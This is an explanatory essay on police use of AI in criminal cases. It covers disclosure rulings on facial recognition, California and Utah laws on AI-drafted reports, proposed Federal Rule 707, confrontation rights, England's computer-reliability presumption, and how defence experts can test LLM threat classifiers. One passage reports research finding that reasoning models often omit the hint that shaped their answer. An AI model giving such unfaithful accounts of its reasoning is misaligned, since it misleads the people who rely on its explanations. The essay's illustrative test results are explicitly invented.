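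### Facial recognition in New Jersey

The closest ruling on a hidden lead is *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), from the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division. In November 2019 a man struck a shop employee with a pistol and took $8,950. A state intelligence centre ran a still from the security camera through facial recognition and found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, who proposed Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then each picked his photograph from a separate set of six. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that Arteaga, who came from Queens, said he had never been to New Jersey.

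The defendant's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name and source code, its error rates, every edited version of the image, and the full list of candidates. The prosecution supplied two. The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the software had produced only a photograph and that the probable cause came from the witnesses.

The appeals court held that the jury could hear the identifications, but it ordered prosecutors to hand over the other 11. It reasoned that if the software proposed the wrong man, the real robber was not among the photographs and the witnesses could not have chosen him. Other names on the candidate list might also point to another suspect. The prosecution argued that the material's value to the defence was speculative. The court replied that the technology was so new that nobody could tell without seeing the material whether it would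 clear Arteaga.

New Jersey's highest court unanimously narrowed the ruling in June 2026, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). Police were investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City when an informant recognised a man called "Fat Daddy" in video from two blocks away and gave them his Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through facial recognition and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. In fact, one search had ranked Miles eighth out of ten, while another had put five pictures of him at the top of its list. The state police had no record of any request, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

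In the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion*, prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because the informant had already led them to Miles, and because the relatives and acquaintances who later identified him in videos and stills never saw a photograph from the software. Fasciale was not persuaded, because none of these witnesses had seen the shooting or named Miles as the gunman, and Miles disputed that police would have interviewed them without the search.

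The court ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools the police had used, including the software's name, manufacturer and version, available error rates, and the operator. Prosecutors also had to disclose how the police had used the tools, including the original photograph, any edited copies, and the matches. Fasciale wrote that such basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. To obtain source code or other trade secrets, the defence must separately show that it needs them.

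The disclosures sought in facial recognition cases carry over quite well to a language model classifier. The tip corresponds to the photograph, the prompt and settings are part of how police used the tool, and the ranked list of suspects corresponds to the list of matches. Error rates may be harder to obtain, because nobody outside a police force is likely to have tested its triage prompt, whereas facial recognition companies can submit their products to public tests by a federal agency.

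The comparison with Arteaga's case is weaker when the model only ranks tips. Facial recognition supplied Arteaga's name, whereas a neighbour had already named the boy, and the model only affected how soon an officer called. The comparison is stronger when a model searches a phone and suggests which of forty contacts is "Dex", because a mistake can lead police to the wrong person.

*Miles* binds only New Jersey's courts, and it relies partly on a state rule that entitles defendants to any relevant material, a broader right than *Brady* gives. Both defendants also found out about the software, and the police report on Miles mentioned the search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that facial recognition errors have led to at least eight wrongful arrests nationally, but that figure includes only cases that came to light.

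### California's law on drafted reports

California has tried to solve this problem for one kind of tool by requiring police to announce it. Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026 as the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, covers reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. It has four main requirements:

- The report must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
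- The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft that the AI produced for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from.

The first draft is probably the most valuable of these to the defence. If the boy's words are "I'll light up the gym" in the draft and "I'll shoot up the gym" in the report, his lawyer can ask the officer about the change. The law provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, so the officer can disown the model's wording but is still responsible for changing it.

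The audit trail required by California's SB 524 need not contain the prompt, the settings or the version of the model. An earlier text of the bill would also have required a log of who changed a report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), but the final law does not. The defence may therefore see that the signed report differs from the draft without knowing whether the officer or a supervisor changed it.

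Police may also have trouble keeping the draft. The digital rights group EFF wrote that Draft One, a popular report-writing tool from the body-camera company Axon, is designed to keep no log of who wrote what. EFF said Axon would therefore have to change the tool, or officers would have to save drafts themselves. The state's public defenders, who sponsored the bill, had told legislators that police would only need to adjust the tool's settings.

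The law does not cover classification. Its definition of artificial intelligence starts with any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, but then limits the section to tools that draft report narratives from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings and tools that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. Programs that rank tips or search phones do neither. Even under the broader wording, the duties would not cover a label in a queue, because they apply only to an "official report" that an officer signs. The law probably would not have applied to the officer in *R v Gibson* either, who gave a chatbot a victim's interview transcript.

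Senator Jesse Arreguín wrote the bill because what goes into a police report can influence "whether or not the state takes away someone's freedom", as he put it in his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. A classifier's label that leads police to send armed officers to a house can also affect whether someone loses their freedom.

### Broader laws and proposals

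Utah passed its law first, and it may cover some classification. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on any police report "or other law enforcement record" created partly with generative AI, and the record's author must certify having checked it. A two-line summary of a tip seems to qualify if police keep it. A one-word label might too, because the law's definition depends on whether the technology can create content, and a language model can do so even when the prompt limits it to four categories. The law would not cover an older classifier that only outputs a score, although its mistakes could do just as much harm.

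Utah does not require police to keep drafts or an audit trail, so a defendant may learn that a model summarised a tip and then find that nobody saved the prompt.

A second Utah bill would have required police to publish their AI policies and disclose which safeguards they had turned off. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) listed several such safeguards, including a setting that inserts obvious errors into a draft to see whether the officer removes them. Breaking the bill's rules would not have kept any evidence out of court. The bill passed the state Senate 28–0 but never became law, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

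The proposal that best fits classifiers is a model statute recommended in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Policing Project, a policing reform group. The statute would cover AI that police use to find leads or corroborate suspicion, as well as AI that writes reports. Police would have to keep an inventory of these tools, publish a policy on them, and state in police reports when they used one. The prosecutor would see that disclosure and could pass it on to the defence. In the boy's case, the report would have to mention that a model ranked the tip, which his lawyer would otherwise have no way to discover. The lawyer would still need the prompt and the other records to test the label.

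### A disclosure in Phoenix

At 12:33 a.m. on 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera, who was allegedly driving at 100 miles an hour on a Phoenix motorway. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car, and all six signs of intoxication in field sobriety tests. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI", a report-writing program, and that all the facts came from the trooper's account (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

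Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner at Quidera's first hearing, found no probable cause and released him. Fenzel wrote that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, in whole or in part. He mentioned that AI might also have produced the officer's signature. He added that the case could still go forward, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). Quidera then missed his court date on 12 November.

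The ruling is open to criticism. Officers often swear to statements that somebody else typed, and what matters is whether the officer vouches for the facts. If the trooper reviewed and signed the text, he vouched for the speed and the open containers, whoever chose the words. A lawyer for the state police said department policy requires troopers to check every draft against body-camera footage and other evidence. But the notice did not state that this trooper had done so, and Fenzel had no draft to compare with the statement, so he could not tell whether Truleo had only corrected the grammar or had supplied the six signs of intoxication.

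In a second case before Fenzel, police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested Vivian Rodriguez on 12 November and disclosed that they had used Draft One. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel rejected the felony charge of aggravated assault because the narrative recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim, not because police had used AI. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about what the AI had contributed.

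On 10 November, between the two arrests, the county attorney's office sent police agencies an email, which Grigg (2026) reported for a local television station in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The office's police liaison, Tom Van Dorn, admitted that prosecutors did not know exactly what judges expected, but offered a standard notice. In it, the officer declares in substance that AI was "solely an administrative writing aid", used for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that it did not establish facts or determine probable cause.

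This wording answers Fenzel's question only if it is true. An officer who asked a program to tidy up a paragraph can sign it honestly, but one whose program wrote the whole first draft from a recording probably cannot, because choosing what to include is more than formatting. If every report carries the same notice, a judge learns nothing from it about a particular report.

### Disclosure or silence

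The trooper in Phoenix would probably have done better to leave the notice out, and other officers will notice that. Suppose that disclosing AI costs a case C on average, that hidden use comes to light with probability d, and that the cost is then H. An officer who cares only about winning gains by staying silent when

d × H < C

If one hidden use in fifty is discovered, the penalty for hiding it must be more than fifty times the loss from disclosing it to deter concealment. California law requires disclosure, but section 13663 sets no penalty for failing to disclose. Utah's failed bill would have expressly protected the evidence.

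Fenzel's rulings could still encourage openness if judges reward detail. He complained in the Gilbert case that he had limited information about the extent of the AI's role, so an officer who attaches the first draft and marks the changes should do better than one who signs a standard notice. Courts could also treat a missing disclosure more harshly than a brief one. Some prosecutors have refused the reports. In September 2024, those in King County, Washington, told police they would not accept narratives written with AI, partly because Draft One kept no record of what the officer had changed, according to Resch.

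The incentive to stay silent is stronger with classifiers than with generated reports. A generated report is in the case file, where its style may reveal that a model wrote it, but a classifier's label can disappear once the officer has acted on it. Outside places like Utah, the officer may also have no specific duty to mention the label.

### Objections from police and suppliers

California's largest police association argued that a notice on every page would make reports look unreliable and give defence lawyers an easy line of attack. The Phoenix case suggests that this concern has some merit. But a notice alone harms a report's credibility more than a full record does. With a full record, police can rebut the attack if the first draft shows that the program only corrected spelling.

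The association also warned that a broad definition would cover spell-checkers, and that officers might break the law without realising. California's final definition avoids most of these problems, but it leaves out triage and evidence search. Utah's second bill had a better solution, exempting from its list of safeguards any tool that does not materially affect an investigation. This would exempt a spell-checker but not a tip classifier.

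Another complaint is that disclosure takes resources. Keeping a draft and a prompt takes little storage, but somebody has to review the records and send them to the defence. Cushing, Masnick and Maass report in *axon* that Axon's chief executive has predicted Draft One could free up a quarter of an officer's time. If so, police could easily spare some of that time for disclosure. But the California committee found only one randomised trial, which detected no difference in the time officers spent on reports.

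The New Jersey police chiefs' association, NJSACOP (2025), objected to disclosing the inner workings of a tool that prosecutors would not use at trial, and wrote that facial recognition had played only a minimal role in the case against Miles. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2025) replied that information about the tool helps the accused by exposing a careless investigation and pointing to other suspects. The chiefs accepted, however, that a defendant could find out how police had used the software. Their main concern was proprietary information such as source code. A defendant can learn a good deal about a prompted classifier without source code by reading the prompt, which the police or their supplier wrote in ordinary English.

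Police have a good reason not to publish a triage prompt. Someone who knows that "urgent threat" means danger within seven days could avoid that label by writing a threat that mentions next month. This is a weaker reason to withhold the prompt from one defendant's lawyer. An American judge can issue a protective order that lets the lawyer and an expert study the prompt without passing it on. In England and Wales, prosecutors who want to withhold sensitive material that meets the disclosure test must ask a judge for permission.

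## When may a model's output be used as evidence in court?

A defence lawyer who obtains the prompt and the model version can use them to argue that the court should exclude the model's output. Prosecutors often won't need that output, because they can show the jury the message itself. But in a weak case against the boy with the tripod, a prosecutor might want a witness to testify that software classified "nobody will ever forget it" as an urgent threat. American law sets a demanding test for such testimony from an expert, but it is much less clear what rule applies to an ordinary police officer.

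### Rule 702 and *Daubert*

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses in federal courts, and many states have a similar rule. The side that calls the expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony is based on enough facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
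4. the expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families relied on scientists to argue that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it, but no single factor is decisive.

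Courts have excluded experts who relied on software they could not explain. Papers prepared for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, describe two such cases. One is *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute about a trust, in which an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages but could not remember his prompt. The judge typed the same question into Copilot on three computers and got three answers. They differed by no more than about $3,000 on a sum of roughly $950,000, but the judge thought any variation cast doubt on using Copilot for evidence.

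In the second case, *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, an expert on patent damages could explain how an AI tool calculated its score but not why the inputs, such as the number of inventors, had much to do with a patent's value, and the court excluded his opinion. An expert on language models could likewise explain fully to a jury how a model generates each word without giving them any reason to think that the label "urgent threat" identifies dangerous people.

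### Applying the test to a threat label

Before anyone can measure a classifier's error rate, they must decide what counts as an error. The claim that a message reads like a threat can be checked against the judgement of careful readers. The claim that the boy who wrote it was planning an attack can be checked only against the facts, which are often unknown. A supplier may have measured how often its classifier is wrong about how messages read, but the jury will probably understand the output as a claim about what the boy was planning.

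The court must also be given the right error rate. Jurors may mistake the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the tool flags, for the share of flagged messages that are harmless. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Even a low false positive rate can mislead when the tool is run on a whole phone. At 1 per cent, it would flag about 600 harmless messages among the boy's 60,000, and a prosecutor could show the jury the two that sound worst.

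The method to be tested would be a particular model with a particular prompt and settings. A published study of the same model with a different prompt is weak support, because the results can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The test should use messages like the defendant's, and people who have not seen the model's answers should supply the correct labels.

The law professor Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, whose article is excerpted in the committee's papers, argue that good independent tests could make up for the lack of an explanation. They borrow a question from two AI textbook authors, who ask whether you would rather board an untried aircraft with a detailed account of why it is safe, or one that has no such account but has completed 100 flights. But Feigenson and Carney wrote in 2025 that nobody appeared to have run tests on generative models that would satisfy *Daubert*. No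 police force has since published such a test for a threat classifier.

The police applied the tool reliably only if they used it the way the testers did. If a detective added "we think he's planning an attack" to the prompt, the published error rate would no longer apply. The same is true if the supplier had replaced the model since the test, or if the testers used single messages from adults and the police ran the tool on a teenager's long conversation in a minority dialect. The expert should also be able to run the message through the tool several times and report how often the label changes.

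Even a well-tested classifier might fail the first requirement, that the testimony help the jury. Jurors can read "nobody will ever forget it" and the messages around it for themselves, so a label mostly adds an appearance of authority. A model could help with slang that jurors don't know, but so could a linguist, whom the defence can question. Rule 704(b) also bars experts in criminal trials from giving an opinion, such as "He intends to attack the school", on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires.

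A judge who applied these rules carefully would probably exclude a threat label today. But Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, and the prosecutor might not call one.

### The officer who pressed the button

A detective who ran a search might tell the jury the software's output without claiming expertise or being able to explain how the program works. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule of evidence squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

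The rules on authentication do little to keep out inaccurate model outputs. They require only that a jury could reasonably find that an item is what the witness says it is, so a printout of a model's label can be authenticated even if the label is wrong. One of these rules, Rule 901(b)(9), mentions showing that a process "produces an accurate result". But *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, found only 19 federal opinions since 2020 that discussed authentication under that rule, and the side offering the evidence had relied on it in only two of them.

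The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft it published in August 2025 applied when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and that evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. The judge could admit the output only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as a digital thermometer.

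In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), counted 59 written public comments by the February deadline. Only three supported the rule as it stood, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

In *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), the American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers for injured people, objected mainly to the word "machine". It gave the example of a nurse who testifies that she checked a patient's electronic chart for allergies. She knows what the chart showed but can't vouch for the hospital's software, and a cautious judge might demand a hearing on it. Phone timestamps and lorry drivers' electronic logs could raise the same problem. The association also thought that tests written for human experts were poorly suited to machines, and that nobody may be able to explain a machine-learning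 system's methods well enough to pass them. It asked the committee to pause and write a narrower rule about machine learning.

The American Bar Association, the country's largest lawyers' organisation, thought the rule was redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. The Department of Justice, which had cast the only vote against publishing the rule, agreed that existing law was enough. Its 13-page letter included a full-page flowchart to make the point, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026).

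Some critics feared that Rule 707 would invite parties to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee on the rule, answered that "the status quo already allows this", because a judge can currently admit a program's conclusion through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability. She proposed that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of everything a machine produces. At the committee's May meeting, she illustrated the difference with Cellebrite, a tool that police use on phones. She said that a copy of the phone's contents contains no conclusion and needs no special rule, but that using the software to identify the owner's key contacts replaces the work of an expert.

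Roth's distinction resolves most of the American Association for Justice's complaint, since the nurse's chart only records what somebody entered. The redundancy argument is harder to dismiss. An ordinary witness may give an opinion only if it is based on what he perceived himself, so an alert judge could exclude the detective's testimony or, as the Department of Justice suggested, insist on an expert. But this depends on the defence lawyer objecting and the judge seeing the problem, and a clear rule would help most when neither does. Nobody seems to know how often that happens. Federal defenders told the committee that AI analysis without an expert is already reaching their cases, while the Department of Justice called the problem hypothetical. According to survey figures in Furman's report, 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had dealt with deepfakes as a disputed issue, but the report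 has no similar count for software's conclusions.

### A better draft, and a delay

On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a revised text. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and sets out the four requirements in full. The side offering the output must give reasonable notice and must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances", a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

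The draft notes that accompany the rule would help a defendant more than the rule would. They tell judges to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether outsiders have evaluated it. A police force that wrote a prompt but never tested it would have no good answer to most of these questions. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output unless an expert can show, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate.

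Even so, the revised rule might not cover a threat label, because it applies only if a human witness would have needed to be an expert to say the same thing. A prosecutor could argue that anyone can recognise a threat. The defence's best reply is that jurors could then recognise one themselves, without software.

The committee chose to put this draft to technologists and trial lawyers first rather than publish it for comment, and scheduled the meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. LCJ, a coalition of large companies and the law firms that defend them, describes the meeting's purpose in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* as deciding first whether Rule 707 and a draft rule on deepfakes are necessary, and only then how to write them.

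The Texas Law Review essay puts the earliest start for Rule 707 at December 2029, and the rule may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The delay has one advantage, because a definition of AI written in 2025 might already need replacing. Meanwhile, the judge will decide whether the detective may tell the jury the software's result.

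Bellin suggests instead extending the hearsay rule to AI by broadening its definition of a statement. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its contents are true, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The rules define a statement as something a person makes, so software's output generally doesn't count. Including AI could help defendants, because the exception for public records largely excludes police findings that prosecutors offer against the accused, and a police classifier's label would resemble such a finding. But other exceptions exist because certain human statements are usually trustworthy, such as what a patient tells a doctor, and courts would have to work out which of the reasons for trusting those statements also apply to a language model.

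### Where the rules of evidence stop

Even a perfect Rule 707 would not affect most uses of a classifier. Under Rule 1101, the federal rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to search and arrest warrants, grand juries, preliminary hearings, bail or sentencing. They also don't bind a judge deciding whether a search was lawful. An officer could cite the label to get a warrant, a prosecutor could cite it to keep the boy in custody, and it could appear in the report the judge reads before sentencing him.

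A warrant still requires probable cause, and the federal sentencing guidelines call for "sufficient indicia of reliability" before a judge relies on disputed information, but neither standard requires an error rate for the model.

Rules about admitting a model's output don't apply when police use it only as a lead. If the label merely sent an officer to the boy's door, the prosecution will offer the rifle and the messages, and the judge will have no output to exclude. Defendants who plead guilty give up the trial at which Rule 707 would have protected them. A strict rule could also encourage police to use untested tools only as leads, where nobody will examine them. A rule of evidence therefore can't replace testing a tool before police adopt it, though that isn't a good reason to admit the output at trial.

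### Who is the witness?

The Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use an absent witness's testimonial statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose is to establish facts for a prosecution. A laboratory report saying that a powder is cocaine usually qualifies, so the prosecution has to call the analyst.

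Software can't take an oath or be cross-examined, and American courts have mostly held that its output is not a witness's statement. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory director testified about a machine's analysis of a driver's blood, although other people had run the tests. The Fourth Circuit found no violation of the driver's right to confront witnesses, because the data came from the machine and not from the technicians.

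Roth criticized this reasoning in *Machine Testimony* (Yale Law Journal, 2017). Courts distrust hearsay because the speaker may have lied, misspoken, misremembered or misperceived, and is not in court to be cross-examined, which could expose these faults. Roth argued that a machine's output can mislead in similar ways because of flaws in its design, inputs or analysis, and that jurors who see only the result cannot tell. In one of her examples, a New York murder case, two programs for interpreting DNA disagreed about whether a sample contained the defendant's DNA.

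One reading of the right of confrontation treats it as a right to test the source of an accusation. For software, this could mean access to the program before trial, records of its earlier outputs, and sometimes testimony from the people who designed it. This approach suits language models well. If a model given the same prompt ten times labels a boy's message "urgent threat" six times and "no police matter" four times, his lawyer can use the difference much as she would use a witness's inconsistent statements.

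A lawyer could type questions to a language model, which she can't do with a blood analyser. The judge in *Weber* asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Copilot's answer was that experts should always verify them. That was sensible advice, but Copilot generated it in the same way as its figures, and it was not evidence of whether those figures were right.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court strengthened the right to confront human analysts. An analyst tested drugs seized from Jason Smith but left the laboratory before his trial. Another analyst read her notes and testified to what he called his own independent opinion. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the notes supported that opinion only if they were true, so the jury was in effect hearing the absent analyst's statements. Prosecutors could not avoid cross-examination by presenting those statements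 as the basis for another analyst's opinion. The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

An expert who repeats a model's label passes on a claim that the defence cannot cross-examine. The same problem arose in *Smith*, but that decision concerns the statements of absent people, so Smith would have gained much less if software had written the notes. Unless courts accept something like Roth's argument, the prosecution may need fewer witnesses when it replaces an analyst with a program.

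The defence's right to question witnesses still covers the people who work with the model. If an officer reviews the label and writes "confirmed, credible threat" for the prosecution's use, she has made a statement, and the defence can insist on questioning her. The same should apply to a witness whose interview a model has summarised, because the claims in the summary are still the witness's. This gives police forces an awkward incentive to automate everything, since having people check the output creates witnesses for the defence to cross-examine.

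### England's presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the side relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought the requirement was burdensome, and reasoned partly that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the older common-law presumption applied instead.

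The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff of offences such as theft and false accounting. The presumption meant that prosecutors didn't have to begin by proving that Horizon worked. Defendants had to produce some evidence that it didn't, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

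Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, tried to show that the Horizon accounting system was unreliable. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon data, and her expert suggested possible faults but had too few records to test for them. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

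The presumption was only partly to blame. The Court of Appeal relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults, and an honest prosecutor would have given Misra the evidence she needed to displace the presumption. But if the Post Office had had to prove Horizon reliable, somebody would have had to look at the error records before each trial.

The presumption that a computer was working properly does almost nothing to show whether a language model's output is right. Horizon's false shortfalls were caused by faults, but a model that labels "light up the gym" as a threat may be mistaken even when it is working exactly as its makers intended, on a computer with nothing wrong with it. A busy court might still treat proof that the system was working properly as evidence that the label is right. The Law Commission's reasoning doesn't fit language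 models either, because a plausible false summary is neither obvious nor the result of wrong data.

English law has better rules for this evidence than the presumption. If the prosecution presents the label as expert opinion, the judge must be satisfied that it has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, and the court's practice directions list questions much like those in *Daubert*. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on it must prove that the information was accurate. In the case of the neighbour's tip, the prosecution might have to prove that what she wrote was true, and the label would then add nothing. Judges can also exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair.

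In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption, and the consultation closed that April. The ministry proposed to focus on software-generated evidence and exclude text messages, photographs, breath-test readings and reports of what a phone contains. This is close to Roth's distinction between a copy of a phone and an analysis of it, and a classifier's label would be the kind of evidence for which the presumption needs reform. The presumption still appears to be in force.

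## How can a person challenge a classification?

Suppose the boy with the tripod is awaiting trial, and his lawyer learns that a model labelled one of his messages a threat. She hires a computer scientist to find out whether the label deserves any weight. The expert can't work out the reason for the label by reading the model, but can test the model the way one tests a breathalyser, by giving it known inputs and recording the results.

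### What the expert needs

The expert needs six things from the police or their supplier:

- **The exact input.** The software may have sent the message alone, or with the twenty messages before it.
- **The prompt**, including any standing instructions that the supplier adds and the detective never sees.
- **The model version.** A product name such as Copilot can cover several models over the life of a case.
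- **The settings**, especially the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.
- **The logs**, which show what else the tool flagged and whether the detective tried several prompts before one produced a flag.
- **Permission to run variations** on the same system or an exact copy.

Lawyers may overlook the sixth item because disclosure law is mostly about handing over documents. The expert can use the first five to describe the test that the police ran, but needs the sixth to check it.

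### Why the same input can give a different answer

A model can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which it should always choose the most probable next token. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They traced the differences to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total. The order depended on how many requests the server was handling at once, so the model's answer could depend on how busy the server was.

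All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens, but 992 then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Tiny differences in the computation change the output only when two continuations are almost equally likely. If a one-word label changes between runs at temperature zero, the model probably gave two labels nearly equal probability, which the defence would want to know. A model that writes pages of reasoning before its label has many more chances to diverge.

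When the researchers kept the calculations in the same order each time, the model produced 1,000 identical texts, though more slowly. A police force that runs its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model usually can't, so the expert may be unable to reproduce the original flag and may have to estimate how often the model produces it.

### When the model is gone

A language model that flags a suspect at the start of a criminal case could be withdrawn before an expert is allowed to test it, and testing its successor would not show what the old model would have done. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, sixteen months after releasing it, and criminal cases can last longer than that. Francisco Arteaga, whom facial recognition had linked to a robbery, spent nearly four years in detention before trial while he sought information about the system, according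 to Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026).

A developer may still have a model it has retired. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A court might be able to order a test on a stored model, but the promise doesn't give defendants a right to such a test. Police can keep a model available for testing by choosing an open one and saving a copy, which may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

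### Reasons that leave out the cause

The police log may include the model's reason for the label, such as "the message suggests a planned attack". A lawyer who disproves this reason has not necessarily shown that the label is wrong.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a police force would have to show that its own model does. If the boy's dialect or name had changed the classification, the stated reason might well mention only the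 gym.

### Tests that still work

The expert can learn a good deal without reproducing the original flag or trusting the stated reason. Suppose the boy speaks African American English and had written "finna light up the gym friday". The expert runs several versions 100 times each. These results are invented:

| Version | Labelled a threat, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original message alone | 90 |
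| Ten rewordings in the same dialect | 76 to 93 each |
| "I'm about to light up the gym on Friday" | 55 |
| Original with a different sender's name | 89 |
| Original with the twenty messages before it | 6 |
| Original on a second model | 40 |

Translating the message into standard English lowers the rate by 35 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would explain a difference of only about 11 points. But the studies of prompts showed that any change of wording can shift a label, so the expert also needs to compare the translation with the ten rewordings. None of the rewordings lowers the rate by more than 14 points, which makes dialect a more likely explanation for the larger drop. Testing several translations would strengthen the finding.

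An expert who tries hundreds of edits will eventually find one that removes the flag, and a competent prosecutor will point this out. The expert should therefore list the edits before testing them and report every result.

If a second model classifies the same text differently, the label depends on which product the police bought. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that the label is correct than it may seem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

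The six is the most useful result for the boy because it shows that the tool flagged a fragment, and that the surrounding conversation about lights and tripods nearly always removes the flag. The label therefore has little value as evidence against him, though the result doesn't prove him innocent. A test could also confirm the flag, but American defence lawyers can generally keep such a result private if they don't use the expert at trial.

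### Trade secrets

Suppliers often refuse to reveal how their tools work because competitors might copy them. Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have denied defendants the source code of forensic software for this reason, according to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. The Pennsylvania court reasoned that nobody could market the program if it were available for free. But showing the code to one expert, under a court order not to share it, does not make the program available for free.

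The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases at all, because it harms defendants, has no sound historical basis and isn't needed to protect the secret's owner.

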